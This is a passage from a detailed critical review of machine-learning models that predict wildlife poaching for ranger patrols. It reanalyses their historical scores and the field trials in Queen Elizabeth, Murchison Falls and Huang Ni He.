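AUPR for predicted finds avoids both difficulties, because it needs no cut-off and tests what CAPTURE was designed to predict. To calculate it, Kar and colleagues multiplied INTERCEPT's attack predictions by the exponential detection curve. INTERCEPT scored 0.45 in 2014 and 0.49 in 2015. CAPTURE scored 0.33 and 0.29, and its best variant scored 0.36 and 0.32. INTERCEPT therefore does seem better at predicting where rangers will find something, though by less than the Lee-Liu scores for 2015 suggest.

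A harder problem is that the training and test data cover the same cells. Slope and distance to a river hardly change from year to year, so a detailed enough tree can isolate individual cells and repeat their old labels. It would then score well wherever finds recur, without having learned which features attract poachers.

Kar and colleagues' cleaning of the test data may have favored models that repeat old labels. They removed about 10% of the data as contradictory, meaning that a test cell had the same landscape features and level of patrol effort (low or high) as a training cell but the opposite label. Few pairs of different cells share the same slope, habitat and distances to roads, water and villages, so most contradictions are probably single cells whose label changed, for example because rangers found snares there in 2009 but none in 2014. A model that repeats old labels gets these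 cells wrong. Kar and colleagues argue that such cells add noise and would make any model look bad, but a forecast for next year has to cover places where poaching starts or stops.

The obvious check is to compare INTERCEPT with a rule that involves no learning and flags a cell if rangers ever found anything there during the training years. Kar and colleagues' published tables omit this comparison, but Gholami's thesis includes it.

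| Lee-Liu score | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTERCEPT | 5.83 | 3.46 | 2.23 |
| Flag every cell with a past find | 4.09 | 3.05 | 3.40 |

The simple rule beats CAPTURE's published scores in 2014 and 2015 and INTERCEPT's in 2016. Its 2014 and 2015 scores are not strictly comparable with INTERCEPT's, which Gholami seems to have taken from the original paper. About 6% of cells were positive in the thesis's 2014 test and 10% in its 2015 test, compared with 3% and 7% in the original paper. This favours INTERCEPT, because rarer positives allow higher Lee-Liu scores. INTERCEPT reached 17% of the maximum possible score in 2014 and 26% in 2015, while the simple rule reached 22% and 30%.

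The rule achieves this by flagging far more cells. In 2014 it flagged about 18% of the park, which included 86% of the cells with finds. INTERCEPT's shorter list may still be more useful to a manager with one spare patrol. But INTERCEPT's advantage over looking up old finds is uncertain, and much smaller than its advantage over CAPTURE.

The drop in 2016 may also reflect how the researchers selected the model. They appear to have chosen the voting rule and the combination of trees based on how well these performed on 2014 and 2015. When many versions are compared on the same test, some of the best one's lead is usually luck, and 2016 was the first year that could not have influenced the choice.

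### One month in the field

In 2016, rangers tested INTERCEPT's predictions for a month in two areas of Queen Elizabeth park, each covering about 9 square kilometres. Kar and colleagues chose areas where the model predicted several attacks and where rangers had rarely patrolled. They gave the rangers GPS coordinates for points in each area. The rangers used their own knowledge to decide where to look, for example around salt licks and watering holes.

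In the second week, the rangers recorded 19 signs of trespass, a category that includes litter and ashes. In the third, they found an active snare and signs of plant harvesting. In the fourth, they found an elephant carcass with its tusks removed, a roll of elephant snares, a cache of ten antelope snares and two racks for roasting fish. Poachers had not yet set the snares in the roll or the cache.

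Kar and colleagues compared these results with the average month from 2003 to 2015 in and around the same areas. They counted each discovery once, so the ten antelope snares count as one finding. The last column shows the share of past months with fewer findings than the test month.

| Type of finding | Test month | Average month | Past months with fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poaching of elephants, buffalo or hippos | 1 | 0.16 | 89% |
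| Other poaching, including snares | 3 | 0.73 | 91% |
| Fishing | 1 | 0.73 | 79% |
| Plant harvesting | 1 | 0.46 | 76% |
| Trespassing | 19 | 0.20 | 100% |
| Total | 25 | 2.28 | |

The rangers made 25 findings against an average of 2.28, which is 11 times as many, though the reported figure is ten. But 19 of the findings were signs of trespassing, and a few people at one campsite could have left many of them. Without trespassing, the rangers made 6 findings against an average of 2.08, or 2.9 times as many. For the two poaching categories alone, they made 4 against an average of 0.89, or 4.5 times as many.

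Even these ratios are hard to interpret, because Kar and colleagues do not adjust them for patrol effort. They chose areas that rangers seldom visited and then sent rangers there. If the rangers walked three times as far as in an average month, they might well have made three times as many findings in any part of the park with ordinary levels of poaching. Luck could also explain some of the result, since about one past month in eleven had at least three findings of snares or other small-scale poaching, even with the usual patrols.

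During the month, rangers found snares and a carcass in places they had treated as less important, which was useful to the park whatever had led them there. The finds are much weaker as evidence about the model, because the rangers visited no areas that INTERCEPT had rated as safe and might have found just as much there.

The researchers soon acknowledged the test's limits. In *Real-World Evaluation and Deployment of Adversary Attack Prediction Models*, Ford called the results promising but said that the models needed more systematic evaluation. Gholami and Ford described the month as a preliminary test, not a controlled experiment. In *Evaluation of Predictive Models for Wildlife Poaching Activity through Controlled Field Test*, Gholami, Ford and colleagues said the test was small because such trials are hard to organise. Xu and colleagues later judged the results inconclusive because there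 was no control group. By then, rangers had completed a larger trial, begun in November 2016, in which they also went to areas where the model predicted few attacks.

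## The hybrid of bagged trees and Markov random fields, tested on 27 areas

The trial that began in November 2016 tested a hybrid of two models. In *Taking it for a Test Drive*, Gholami and colleagues set out to improve on INTERCEPT, which ignored missed snares and changes over time. They used a new ensemble of decision trees for the whole park, but replaced its predictions with those of a Markov random field (MRF) in the few places with the most finds. The MRF is a network that treats attacks as hidden, as CAPTURE does, and also links neighbouring cells.

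### Bagging

A single decision tree is unstable. If a few records change, the software may choose a different test at the top of the tree, and then every test below it may change too. Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, proposed building many trees on slightly different data and combining them:

1. Draw records at random from the original data until the new set is as large as the old one. Each record stays available after it is drawn, so some appear several times and others not at all.
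2. Build a tree on the new set.
3. Repeat both steps many times.
4. Average the trees' predictions, or let the trees vote.

Statisticians call a set drawn this way a bootstrap sample, and "bagging" is short for "bootstrap aggregating". Each sample leaves out about 37% of the original records on average, enough to make the trees differ.

If each tree has a 40% chance of missing an attack on a certain cell, a majority vote of 51 independent trees has only about a 7% chance of missing it. Bagged trees gain less than this because they are built on random samples of the same records, so they are not independent. In Breiman's tests on eleven data sets, bagging reduced the error rate of classification trees by between 6% and 77%.

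Voting can also make a bad predictor worse. If each tree has a 40% chance of flagging the attacked cell, a majority vote of 51 trees will miss it about 93% of the time. This matters for ranger records because snares that rangers never found are missing from every bootstrap sample. Bagging reduces errors caused by chance variation in the data, but it cannot correct a bias shared by all the records.

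Gholami and colleagues gave each cell one label for the whole training period, as Kar and colleagues had done for INTERCEPT, but they got the best results with five years of records. Kar and colleagues had given INTERCEPT's five trees different settings, whereas bagged trees differ only because each is trained on a random sample of the data.

### The Markov random field

In a Markov random field, each uncertain quantity depends directly only on its neighbours. Here the quantities are hidden attacks, one for every cell in every year. A cell's neighbours are the eight cells around it and the same cell a year earlier. The model calculates *u*, the share of these neighbours that it predicts poachers attacked, and gives the probability of an attack by CAPTURE's formula, exp(z) ÷ (1 + exp(z)), with

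z = α₀ + α₁x₁ + … + αₖxₖ + αᵤu + α꜀cₜ₋₁

The *x*s are landscape features, such as slope, forest cover, animal density and distance from the nearest patrol post, and cₜ₋₁ is the previous year's patrol effort. Because it uses past patrol effort, the MRF can make forecasts, unlike the original CAPTURE. The weight on past effort also lets the model account for poachers who avoid places where rangers have been active.

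In an invented example, the terms other than *u* add up to −2, and the weight on *u* is 4. The chance of an attack is 12% if poachers attacked none of the nine neighbours, 34% if they attacked three and 66% if they attacked six. Because *u* is a simple average, an attack on the cell itself last year counts no more than an attack on an adjacent cell this year. Last year's attack multiplies the odds of a new one by about 1.6 here, compared with about 70 in one of CAPTURE's fitted models.

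A detection layer gives the probability that rangers find signs of an attack if there was one:

P(oₜ = 1 if aₜ = 1) = exp(v) ÷ (1 + exp(v))

v = β₀ + β₁d + β₂cₜ

where *d* is the distance from the nearest patrol post and cₜ is current patrol effort. Unlike in CAPTURE, detection levels off as effort rises. But this layer leaves out terrain, so it treats a thicket and a bare slope alike.

Distance from the patrol post appears in both layers, so if finds are rare far from any post, it is hard to tell whether attacks are few or detection is poor. Only differences in patrol effort and the pattern among neighbouring cells can help separate the two.

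Gholami and colleagues fitted the weights by expectation-maximisation, the method used for CAPTURE. Links between neighbouring cells complicate the fitting, because each cell's chance of attack affects its neighbours' chances and is affected by them in turn. The researchers avoided this loop by calculating *u* from the previous round's results and holding it fixed during each round.

The researchers trained the Markov random field on three years of records at a time. More years would have improved the predictions but taken too long to process. They also used only cells that rangers had patrolled in every one of those years, since a model of change over time needs regular observations.

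### One set of weights or 22

An MRF with one set of weights for the whole park gives each feature the same effect on poachers everywhere. If poachers in one district set snares along rivers and those in another avoid rivers, the weight for rivers may end up near zero, which is wrong for both districts. Rangers at different posts may also search and record differently.

Gholami and colleagues therefore divided the park into 22 clusters and gave each its own weights. They grouped the park's cells by landscape features and map coordinates, using a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the cells as overlapping clouds of points and assigns each cell to the cloud it most probably belongs to. They chose 22 so that each cluster would contain one or two of the park's 37 patrol posts, which should make patrol practices fairly uniform within a cluster.

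Local weights require more data. An average cluster has about 115 cells, so three years provide at most about 345 records, few of them positive, to estimate at least 13 weights. The MRF's performance varied widely between clusters. The researchers therefore ranked the clusters by finds per kilometre and used the MRF only in the top 15%, about three of the 22. Even there, it covers only the regularly patrolled cells, and the bagged trees make all other predictions.

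The table gives Lee-Liu scores for the hybrid and several alternatives on three test years.

| Model | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, local weights | 6.44 | 4.32 | 4.88 |
| Hybrid, local weights, no links between neighbours | 6.31 | 4.32 | 4.79 |
| Bagged trees alone | 6.18 | 3.83 | 4.75 |
| INTERCEPT | 5.83 | 3.46 | 2.23 |
| Flag every cell with a past find | 4.09 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
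| AdaBoost | 2.86 | 2.61 | 2.84 |
| Hybrid, one set of weights | 1.44 | 1.14 | 0.91 |
| RUSBoost | 1.12 | 1.03 | 1.25 |

With one set of weights, the hybrid scored little better than a model that predicts attacks everywhere, which scores 1, and in 2016 it scored worse. Its 2014 scores imply that it flagged about 29% of cells and that rangers had found signs of poaching in only 12% of those. The hybrid with local weights flagged less than 5% of cells, and 65% of those were correct.

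Gholami and colleagues conclude from this that poachers behave differently in different parts of the park. That may be true, but the comparison also changed where the MRF was used. The version with one set of weights used it in every regularly patrolled cell, while the version with local weights used it in only about three clusters and relied on the trees elsewhere. A poor MRF would do much less damage in the second version, whatever its weights. In the 2014 test, the hybrid also did best with the MRF limited to the top 15% of clusters, so even with local weights the MRF seems to have been worse than the trees in much of the park. To isolate the effect of local weights, the researchers would have had to use both kinds of MRF in the same clusters.

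### How much the MRF adds

Most of the hybrid's success comes from bagging. Adding the MRF raised the Lee-Liu score by 4% in 2014, 13% in 2015 and 3% in 2016. The researchers chose the 15% cut-off using the 2014 test, so that year's gain is probably overstated. They kept a similar cut-off for 2015 and 2016, so those results are fairer.

The published scores also show roughly how many alarms lie behind these gains. The figures below are scaled to 1,000 test cells.

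| Per 1,000 cells | Cells with finds | Flagged by bagged trees | Of these, correct | Flagged by hybrid | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 54 | 47 | 29 | 45 | 29 |
| 2015 | 99 | 73 | 52 | 89 | 61 |
| 2016 | 99 | 81 | 61 | 89 | 66 |

In 2014, the MRF removed about two false alarms and found no additional attacks. In 2015, it added 16 alarms, of which nine were correct. A park with spare rangers might value those nine, but the trees might also have found some of them with a lower alarm threshold. The links between neighbouring cells contributed even less. Without them, the score fell by 0.13 in 2014, did not change in 2015 and fell by 0.09 in 2016.

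The gain from bagging itself is more convincing. In all three years, the bagged trees beat the simple rule of flagging every cell with a past find, whereas INTERCEPT did not beat it in 2016. In 2014, 62% of the trees' alarms were correct, compared with 26% of the rule's.

The hybrid's lead over INTERCEPT is less certain for 2014 and 2015, because INTERCEPT's scores for those years seem to come from the original data, which was prepared differently. AdaBoost's score on the new data was more than twice its score in Kar and colleagues' tests, so the new data may have been easier to predict. RUSBoost, which combines boosting with random sampling to handle class imbalance, still did little better than flagging every cell.

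### Choosing the 27 areas

Gholami and colleagues designed this trial to test whether a model could identify places with few snares as well as places with many, so they needed patrols in both. INTERCEPT's field test and Critchlow and colleagues' patrol trial did not have this aim.

They first generated every block of 3 by 3 cells that lay entirely within 5 km of a patrol post and that rangers had patrolled neither very often nor very rarely, so that the training data would be of similar quality throughout. This gave 544 candidates. They classed a block as high-risk if the model predicted attacks in at least five of its nine cells, and as low-risk otherwise, which made 50 candidates high-risk and 494 low-risk.

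The candidate blocks overlapped heavily. They contained 4,896 cells, counting repeats, while the park has only 2,522. A single hot spot could therefore produce many high-risk blocks, each shifted by a kilometre from the next. For the trial, the researchers allowed no overlaps and at most two blocks per patrol post, since each post had a limited number of rangers. They ended up with 5 high-risk and 22 low-risk areas, covering 243 square kilometres.

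The design seems to have changed. In a summary written while the trial was under way, Ford described three groups, with high, medium and low shares of predicted attacks, which a clustering algorithm would separate. The published analysis uses two groups and a cut-off of 50%. The change may have been practical, because so few blocks had many predicted attacks. But a cut-off chosen after the first finds came in would make the results less reliable, and the published account does not give the date of the change.

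The researchers did not tell the rangers which areas were high-risk. Rangers who expected snares might have searched harder and found more, which would have made the predictions look better than they were. The rangers patrolled the 27 areas in addition to their normal duties. The analysis covers only snaring and excludes anything the rangers saw on the way to an area.

### What the rangers found

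Over five months, from November 2016 to March 2017, the rangers walked about 452 km inside the areas. (Gholami and colleagues write in their abstract that the patrols covered over 450 square kilometres, apparently confusing the distance walked with the area.)

| | High-risk areas | Low-risk areas |
|---|---|---|
| Areas | 5 | 22 |
| Areas with any snare observations | 2 | 3 |
| Snare observations | 15 | 4 |
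| Kilometres walked | 129.54 | 322.33 |
| Kilometres per area | 25.9 | 14.7 |
| Finds per kilometre | 0.116 | 0.012 |

Rangers made 9.3 times as many finds per kilometre in the high-risk areas as in the low-risk ones. Gholami and colleagues report "twelve times", which matches the ratio of the two rates if they are first rounded to 0.12 and 0.01. Gholami (2018) repeats that figure in *Spatio-Temporal Model for Wildlife Poaching Prediction Evaluated through a Controlled Field Test*. A workshop summary by Gholami and colleagues gives "over ten times", which is also slightly too high. The summary says the trial lasted eight months but gives the same totals, so these probably cover only the first five months.

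Rangers across the whole park had made 0.04 finds per kilometre in the same months a year earlier. The high-risk areas in the test had about three times that rate, and the low-risk areas about a third of it.

The rangers also walked 77% further in the average high-risk area than in the average low-risk one, although they did not know the labels. Their own experience may have led them to the areas that the model rated high-risk, or those areas may have been easier to walk through. Dividing by distance corrects for this only roughly, because rangers who go where they expect snares may find more per kilometre as well as walk further.

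### Two areas with nearly all the finds

The published averages and standard deviations imply that the two high-risk areas with any finds had 12 and 3, and the three low-risk areas had 2, 1 and 1. One area therefore accounts for 12 of the 19 finds in the trial.

If rangers walked an average distance in each of the four other high-risk areas, they made about 0.03 finds per kilometre. That is a little over twice the rate in the low-risk areas and below the previous year's average for the park. Most of the ninefold difference comes from a single block of 9 square kilometres.

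Gholami and colleagues call the difference between 15 finds in the high-risk areas and 4 elsewhere significant but do not report a statistical test. If each find were independent and equally likely on every kilometre walked, the chance of at least 15 of the 19 falling in the high-risk areas would be about 1 in 120,000. But finds are not independent, because one poacher can set a dozen snares in an afternoon, and rangers who find one snare will probably look around for more. This clustering makes such an uneven split more likely to occur by chance than the calculation assumes.

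It is safer to treat each area as one observation. Five areas picked at random from the 27 would include 15 or more of the finds about 3.4% of the time. That is still some evidence for the model, though the calculation doesn't adjust for the extra walking in the high-risk areas. Rangers found something in 2 of the 5 high-risk areas and 3 of the other 22. On that measure, which ignores the number of finds in each area, chance alone would produce a difference at least that favourable to the model about 22% of the time. The area with 12 finds had a 19% chance of being among the high-risk five by luck.

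The results moderately support the claim that the model can rank areas by how many snares rangers will find. They give less support to the researchers' claim that it predicted where snaring would not occur. Rangers walked about 1.6 km per cell in the low-risk areas over the five months. According to the detection curve fitted to the first Cambodian experiment with planted snares, that much walking would reveal only about 16% of the snares present, so the four finds would represent about two dozen snares.

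The trial also could not show how much each part of the hybrid contributed to the result. The MRF made predictions in only about three clusters, so the bagged trees alone probably determined the labels of most areas. A list of past finds might have produced a similar ranking. In the historical tests, between 75% and 86% of the cells with finds also had at least one in the training years. Gholami and colleagues do not report how many earlier finds each of the 27 areas had, so it is unclear whether the block with 12 finds was already a known hot spot.

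Xu and colleagues considered this trial more convincing than INTERCEPT's month in the field, but criticised it for using only two risk groups and so few high-risk areas. Of the 27 areas that rangers visited, 19% were high-risk. Xu and colleagues gave the figure as 9%, which is the share among the 544 candidate areas.

Later trials used three risk groups. The researchers also looked for a way to replace the MRF, which was slow to train. In the 2018 paper, Gholami planned a model built entirely from decision trees that would still account for attacks the rangers had missed.

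## iWare-E, an ensemble sorted by patrol effort, tested in Murchison Falls

The all-tree model appeared in 2018 as iWare-E, short for "imperfect-observation aware ensemble" (pronounced roughly like "ivory"). Gholami and colleagues designed it to reflect that finding nothing is stronger evidence that a cell has no snares after a long search than after a short one. INTERCEPT had given both searches the same label. At the detection rate fitted to the first Cambodian experiment, a fruitless 1 km walk lowers a cell's chance of holding a snare from 30% to 28%, while a fruitless 10 km walk lowers it to 12%.

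### Sorting the records

iWare-E trains several predictors on the same records, and each one ignores a different share of the doubtful negatives:

1. The researchers choose a series of patrol-effort thresholds. They used 16, evenly spaced from 0 to 7.5 km per cell in three months, and stopped there because few rows had more effort.
2. For each threshold, they copy the training records and delete the negatives from searches shorter than the threshold. They keep every positive, since a find is certain however short the walk.
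3. They train one learner on each copy. Each learner is itself a bagged ensemble, either of decision trees or of support vector machines, another standard kind of classifier.
4. To predict for a cell, they take the effort that rangers will spend there and average the outputs of all learners whose thresholds do not exceed it. The weights in this average come from a trial run on 2013 data.

Here is how three thresholds would sort four invented records.

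| Record | Effort | Result | Learner with threshold 0 | Threshold 1.5 km | Threshold 4 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 km | Nothing found | Kept | Deleted | Deleted |
| B | 1 km | Snare found | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| C | 2 km | Nothing found | Kept | Kept | Deleted |
| D | 5 km | Nothing found | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Share of positives | | | 25% | 33% | 50% |

If the four cells have identical landscapes, each learner can only predict the share of positives in its training data. For a similar cell where rangers plan to walk 1 km, only the first learner is used, and the prediction is 25%. At 2 km, the first two are used, and their equally weighted average is 29%. At 5 km, all three are used, and the average is 36%. The prediction therefore rises with effort, as the chance of a find should.

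The paper's pseudocode reverses the voting rule, but its explanation supports the rule as described above. In the pseudocode, every learner votes on a cell with little patrol effort and only the strictest learner votes on a cell with a lot, so the three predictions would be 36%, 42% and 50%. Fang, Ford and colleagues have published the project's code in *Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS)*.

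With all 16 thresholds, the filter in effect gives more weight to negatives from longer searches. A search of 0.7 km that finds nothing is used to train two learners, one of 3.2 km seven, and one of more than 7.5 km all 16.

### Filtering compared with hidden attacks

Filtering by patrol effort is much faster than modelling attacks as hidden variables. On a computer with 8 GB of memory, iWare-E with decision trees took about three minutes per park. The hybrid of bagged trees and Markov random fields took 4.3 hours for Murchison Falls and 2.9 hours for Queen Elizabeth, mostly because of expectation-maximisation.

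iWare-E is also more robust than CAPTURE. CAPTURE modeled detection as rising in proportion to coverage, a mistake that could distort its estimates of where poachers went. iWare-E needs no formula for detection and has no starting values that could lead the fitting to a poor solution.

The drawback is that its output no longer has a clear meaning. Suppose poachers set snares in 30% of 1,000 similar cells, and rangers walk 1 km in 900 of them and 10 km in the other 100. At the Cambodian detection rate, they find snares in 48 cells. A learner with a 5 km threshold keeps all 48 positives but only the 80 negatives from cells where rangers walked 10 km, so it predicts 38%. That is higher than the chance of an attack (30%) and nearly twice the chance that a 10 km search finds a snare (20%). If all cells are alike, the overestimate doesn't harm the ranking.

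The ranking gets worse when heavily patrolled cells differ from the rest. Suppose rangers walk 10 km in each of 500 cells near patrol posts and 1 km in each of 500 remote cells, and poachers again attack 30% of each group.

| | Near posts | Remote |
|---|---|---|
| Cells that hold snares | 30% | 30% |
| Prediction of a learner trained on all records | 20% | 3% |
| Prediction of a learner with a 5 km threshold | 20% | 100% |

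The filter has deleted every remote negative and kept the remote positives, so the stricter learner's training data for remote areas contains only attacks. In real parks a few remote cells get long searches, which reduces the effect, but the estimate for remote areas then depends on those few cells.

The voting rule gives some protection, because strict learners do not vote on cells where rangers will walk only a short distance. This protection is lost when researchers map risk assuming the same patrol effort everywhere, as Gholami and colleagues did when they reanalysed the Queen Elizabeth trial using 4.5 km for every cell.

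A model with hidden attacks could use its detection formula to correct its estimates for remote cells, if the formula is right. Neither approach is obviously safer, and the choice can change the map. *Rangers and modellers collaborate to build and evaluate spatial models* (2020) applies several corrections for non-random patrols to records of 201 elephant carcasses in Zimbabwe's Zambezi Valley. The corrected maps of poaching differed from the uncorrected map and from each other.

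### Two sets of historical scores

Gholami and colleagues trained each model on six years of records and tested it on the next year, using three-month periods. In the first posted version of their paper, they reported an improvement of up to 34% in AUC over the hybrid. A Ugandan research repository now lists the paper as a "Corrected Version" whose abstract omits this figure, and Gholami gives much lower scores in the 2019 thesis. The table shows AUC, with iWare-E using decision trees.

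| Test | Bagged trees | Markov random field | Hybrid | iWare-E, first posted | iWare-E, 2019 thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, 2014 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Murchison Falls, 2015 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Murchison Falls, 2016 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Queen Elizabeth, 2014 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Queen Elizabeth, 2015 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
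| Queen Elizabeth, 2016 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

The thesis scores are preferable. Xu and colleagues later retested a modified, tree-based iWare-E on data from the same parks and years, and its AUC averaged 0.70 in Murchison Falls and 0.72 in Queen Elizabeth.

On the scores reported in the thesis, iWare-E beats plain bagged trees in every test, by 0.06 to 0.12, so sorting the negatives by effort helps. Compared with the hybrid, it scores between 0.01 worse and 0.03 better, and its main advantage is speed.

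In Murchison Falls, iWare-E's Lee-Liu scores were 1.02, 1.01 and 0.89, about what a model that flags every cell would get. In Queen Elizabeth it scored between 1.21 and 1.75. The hybrid, which had scored above 4 in yearly tests on that park, scored only 1.06 to 1.34 in these quarterly ones. The cut-off partly explains the low scores, since iWare-E flagged around 40% of the rows in Murchison Falls. Predicting the quarter in which rangers will find something is probably also harder than predicting the year.

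Like the original CAPTURE, the 2018 model uses patrol effort from the test period, which would not be available when making a forecast. Xu and colleagues later removed this feature.

Gholami and colleagues also applied iWare-E to the 27 areas of the Queen Elizabeth trial, using patrol results up to June 2017. The areas it rated high-risk contained 20 of the 22 observations, compared with 17 for the hybrid. But iWare-E rated as many as ten areas high-risk in a period, while the hybrid always rated five, so iWare-E's high-risk areas averaged fewer observations. The single observation from the first three months had about a 15% chance of falling in one of iWare-E's four high-risk areas by luck. Yet the 2018 paper reports a p-value of 0.002 for that period, which the thesis raises to 0.064.

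### Planning with predictions that depend on effort

Because iWare-E's predictions change with effort, a patrol planner can estimate how much another kilometre in a cell would raise the chance of a find. Suppose the model gives cell X a 10% chance of a find after 1 km, 16% after 2 km and 18% after 3 km, and gives cell Y 7%, 9% and 10%. A team that can patrol 3 km does best with 2 km in X and 1 km in Y, for 0.23 expected finds, compared with 0.18 if it patrols all 3 km in X.

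Gholami and colleagues calculate the prediction for each cell at several effort levels and join the points with straight lines, which optimisation software can handle. The software then searches for patrols that start and end at a post and have the highest total of predicted finds. The earlier black-box planner allowed only fixed levels of effort. In simulations, the new planner achieved up to 150% more predicted finds and matched the earlier planner's results up to 400 times faster.

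iWare-E predicts these finds, so the gain shows better optimisation but not necessarily more snares removed. The filter's bias also affects the planner, because more effort in a remote cell adds the votes of stricter learners, whose predictions there may be high because the filter deleted negatives.

The researchers extended the planner to two successive rounds, since a cell's prediction also depends on the previous round's effort. If patrols deter poachers, rangers will find less in the second round, so maximising finds over both rounds counts deterrence as a loss. CAPTURE's planner minimised undetected attacks, which made deterrence a benefit.

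### Five months in Murchison Falls

From November 2017 to March 2018, rangers tested iWare-E with bagged trees in Murchison Falls. Gholami describes the park as roughly circular and mostly grassland, with a protected core and most poaching near the edges. The researchers chose 2 by 2 km blocks that rangers had seldom patrolled and sorted them into high, medium and low risk, using the risk predicted for a level of patrolling the rangers could probably manage. They did not tell the rangers each block's group. Rangers did not reach every block, so Xu and colleagues count only patrolled cells. A "find" is a cell where rangers saw signs of poaching. The last column gives finds per kilometre, calculated from the published totals.

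| Period and risk group | Cells patrolled | Finds | Km walked | Km per cell | Finds per cell | Finds per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov–Dec, high | 18 | 6 | 71.6 | 4.0 | 0.33 | 0.084 |
| Nov–Dec, medium | 21 | 5 | 31.9 | 1.5 | 0.24 | 0.157 |
| Nov–Dec, low | 10 | 2 | 12.6 | 1.3 | 0.20 | 0.159 |
| Jan–Mar, high | 36 | 17 | 197.4 | 5.5 | 0.47 | 0.086 |
| Jan–Mar, medium | 34 | 7 | 83.4 | 2.5 | 0.21 | 0.084 |
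| Jan–Mar, low | 13 | 1 | 45.1 | 3.5 | 0.08 | 0.022 |

In both periods, rangers found more per cell in higher-risk areas. Xu and colleagues report an overall p-value of about 0.01. The same test gives 0.70 for the first period alone and 0.008 for the second, so nearly all the evidence comes from the second. The test also does not account for the clustering of snares.

Dividing finds by distance walked reverses the order of the risk groups in the first period. Rangers walked about three times as far in each high-risk cell as in each low-risk one, but made roughly half as many finds per kilometre there. Over the whole trial, the 38 finds were split among the three groups roughly in proportion to the distances walked, with a p-value of about 0.5.

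Xu and colleagues give a weak reason for dividing by cells. They write that the model makes a yes-or-no prediction for each cell, not one that varies with effort. But iWare-E is distinctive because its predictions vary with effort, and the same paper maps the predicted risk in Murchison Falls at several levels of effort. The researchers also needed to assume a level of effort to group the blocks.

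A better argument for measuring finds per cell is that each cell can count as a find only once. After rangers find a snare, walking further in that cell adds kilometres but no finds, so thorough searching lowers finds per kilometre. Rangers may also have walked further in some cells because they had just found a snare and were looking for more. Finds per cell therefore favour the high-risk group, and finds per kilometre count against it.

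The exponential detection curve offers a compromise, if every cell in a group is assumed to have received the group's average effort. In the first period, the high-risk cells had more estimated poaching than the low-risk ones only if each kilometre walked in an attacked cell had at least a 47% chance of revealing signs. In the second period, they had more at any detection rate. Low-risk cells also had fewer finds than medium-risk ones that period, even though rangers walked further in each. This is reasonable evidence that the model could identify areas with less poaching, though it depends on one find in 13 cells.

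Rangers walked further in the high-risk cells without knowing the labels, and Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's predictions match the rangers' own judgement. If so, the rangers might have ranked the blocks about as well without the model. The trial did not compare the model with a ranking by rangers or with a simple rule such as "patrol near the edge". Also, if rangers had walked the same distance in every cell, the choice of denominator would not have mattered.

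### Adding experts' judgements to the data

If rangers do know where poachers go, researchers can put that knowledge into the training data. Gurumurthy, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching*, tried this with WWF staff and rangers at Huang Ni He, a reserve for Siberian tigers in north-east China. An average season there produced about 30 positive cells, 9,300 negative ones and 44,500 that nobody patrolled. (Those counts do not fit the reserve as the paper describes it, with 75 square kilometres and a 1 km grid.)

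Scoring 50,000 cells by hand was impractical, so the researchers used k-means, a standard clustering method, to group cells with similar features into 40 clusters. Experts scored the threat in each cluster from 1 to 10, then did the same for a second division into 50 clusters. Each cell received the lower of its two cluster scores. Unpatrolled cells that scored at least 6 went into the training data as positives.

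The researchers also added a random sample of unpatrolled cells as negatives, reasoning that rangers stay away from places where they expect no poaching. In every version shown here, they duplicated the real positives until there were about as many positives as negatives, because otherwise the trees predicted no poaching anywhere.

| Added to the training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | Lee-Liu score |
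|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 31% | 0.219 | 14.60 |
| Positives from expert scores | 5% | 35% | 0.087 | 4.99 |
| Unpatrolled cells as negatives | 19% | 27% | 0.223 | 14.05 |
| Both | 18% | 31% | 0.227 | 15.42 |

Adding expert scores alone cut the Lee-Liu score by two-thirds, because it caused many more false alarms. Adding both expert scores and the extra negatives raised it by 6%. Gurumurthy and colleagues conclude that human knowledge improves the predictions, but such a small gain is weak evidence because they also report that results varied widely between runs. They also mixed seasons at random in their tests instead of predicting a later season from earlier ones.

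How the researchers questioned the experts also mattered. When they asked which ranges of features, such as distance to a river, went with a high threat, some answers conflicted with the records. They dropped the conflicting ranges and used the remaining four to choose 1,000 new positives, but the Lee-Liu score fell from 14.05 to 10.88. The experts may have been wrong about those features, or they may have known of poaching that patrols had missed. Because the score is based on what patrols found, it can't be used to determine which explanation is right.

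Rangers field-tested the version of the model without the expert scores. In October 2017 they spent two days on two routes through seldom-patrolled areas where the model predicted poaching, and found 22 snares. Over the following winter, 34 patrols guided by the model found seven snares, or about one for every 14 hours of patrolling. The rangers attributed the drop to a tougher policy on poaching in China. Neither test included areas that the model rated as safe. The reserve's forest bureau continued to work with researchers, and *Data-Driven Multimodal Patrol Planning for Anti-poaching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) covers patrols there that combine driving and walking.

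The 22 snares also give reason to doubt the added negatives. iWare-E discards a negative if the search was too short, while Gurumurthy and colleagues created negatives in cells that nobody had searched. Because there are so few positives, most of those labels are probably correct. But where rangers have missed a poaching area, the added negatives train the model to predict no poaching there.

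## Gaussian processes, tested in Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary

A cell can get a low risk score because rangers have searched many similar cells and found nothing, or because hardly any records come from places like it. A patrol planner would want to know which, but the original iWare-E did not show this. Xu and colleagues therefore rebuilt it around Gaussian processes, which attach a measure of uncertainty to every prediction. They tested the new version in Srepok, the Cambodian sanctuary with by far the fewest recorded finds.

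### How a Gaussian process works

Logistic regression finds the best weights for a fixed formula. A Gaussian process instead starts with infinitely many functions, each of which gives a risk score to every combination of features such as slope, forest cover and distance to a river. At first, the most probable functions are smooth ones, which give similar scores to similar cells. Functions that fit the ranger records then become more probable, and the others become less probable. For any cell, the prediction is the average score across all the functions, weighted by probability, and the variance of the scores measures the uncertainty.

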